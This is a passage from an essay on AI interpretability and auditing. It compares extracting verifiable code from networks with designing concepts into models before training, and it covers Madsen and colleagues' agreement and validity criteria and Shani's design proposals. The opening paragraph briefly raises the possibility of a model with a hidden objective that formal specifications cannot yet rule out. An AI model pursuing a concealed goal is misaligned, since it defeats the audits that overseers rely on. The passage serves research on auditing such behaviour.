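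Checking the extracted code against a formal specification and then running it in place of the network would solve two problems with extracted rules. Nobody would have to read the code, so its length would matter much less. A poor translation might work badly, but it couldn't conceal what the system in use was doing. However, the extraction has worked only on very small networks, such as the recurrent ones that Michaud, Tegmark and their colleagues turned into Python in 2024. Someone would also have to write the specification, and while "never send data to this address" is easy to state formally, nobody knows how to formally state "has no hidden objective".

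The advocates of 2026 would leave most of the network as it is and add concepts to it. Madsen and colleagues argue that probes, SAEs and other post-hoc methods share one root problem, which is that training never gave the model a reason to be explainable in those terms. They set out conditions that an explanation should meet. Two of these concern interventions:

- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts how much an intervention will change the output. If it predicts that removing a concept lowers a token's score by 4.5, the score should fall by that amount, within a stated tolerance.
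- Validity: the intervention puts the model in a state for which training prepared it. Replacing a word with a blank is a fair test only if the model has learned to handle blanks.

These standards are useful for any auditing tool, including post-hoc ones. Researchers who switch off a neuron and measure the effect are already testing for something like agreement, though they often can't show validity.

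Madsen and colleagues also point out that two models with the same accuracy can work differently inside and so produce contradictory explanations. Rudin saw the variety of equally good models as a reason to expect that one of them is simple, whereas Madsen and colleagues see it as a reason to fix the list of concepts before training. The variety isn't a serious problem for a single audit, because the auditor wants to know how one model works. A fixed list would be more helpful for comparing successive versions of a model, since the auditor could look up the same concept in each, though the concept's name would still have to describe what the unit encodes in every version.

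Shani proposes more broadly that developers treat concepts as a basic design choice, like the way a model divides text into tokens. They could introduce concepts at several points. Changing what the model is trained to predict takes relatively little compute but leaves the network opaque. Building concepts into the architecture lets people find and edit them but requires more invasive changes. Using concepts while the model generates text slows generation.

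Shani acknowledges that a model designed to represent a concept may instead represent something that correlates with it. Researchers could retrain a concept-based model from different random starting points and check whether its concepts stay the same, as others have done with SAE features. Shani also notes that no shared benchmark compares designed concepts with those recovered after training. The two camps disagree partly because nobody has tested their methods on the same task.
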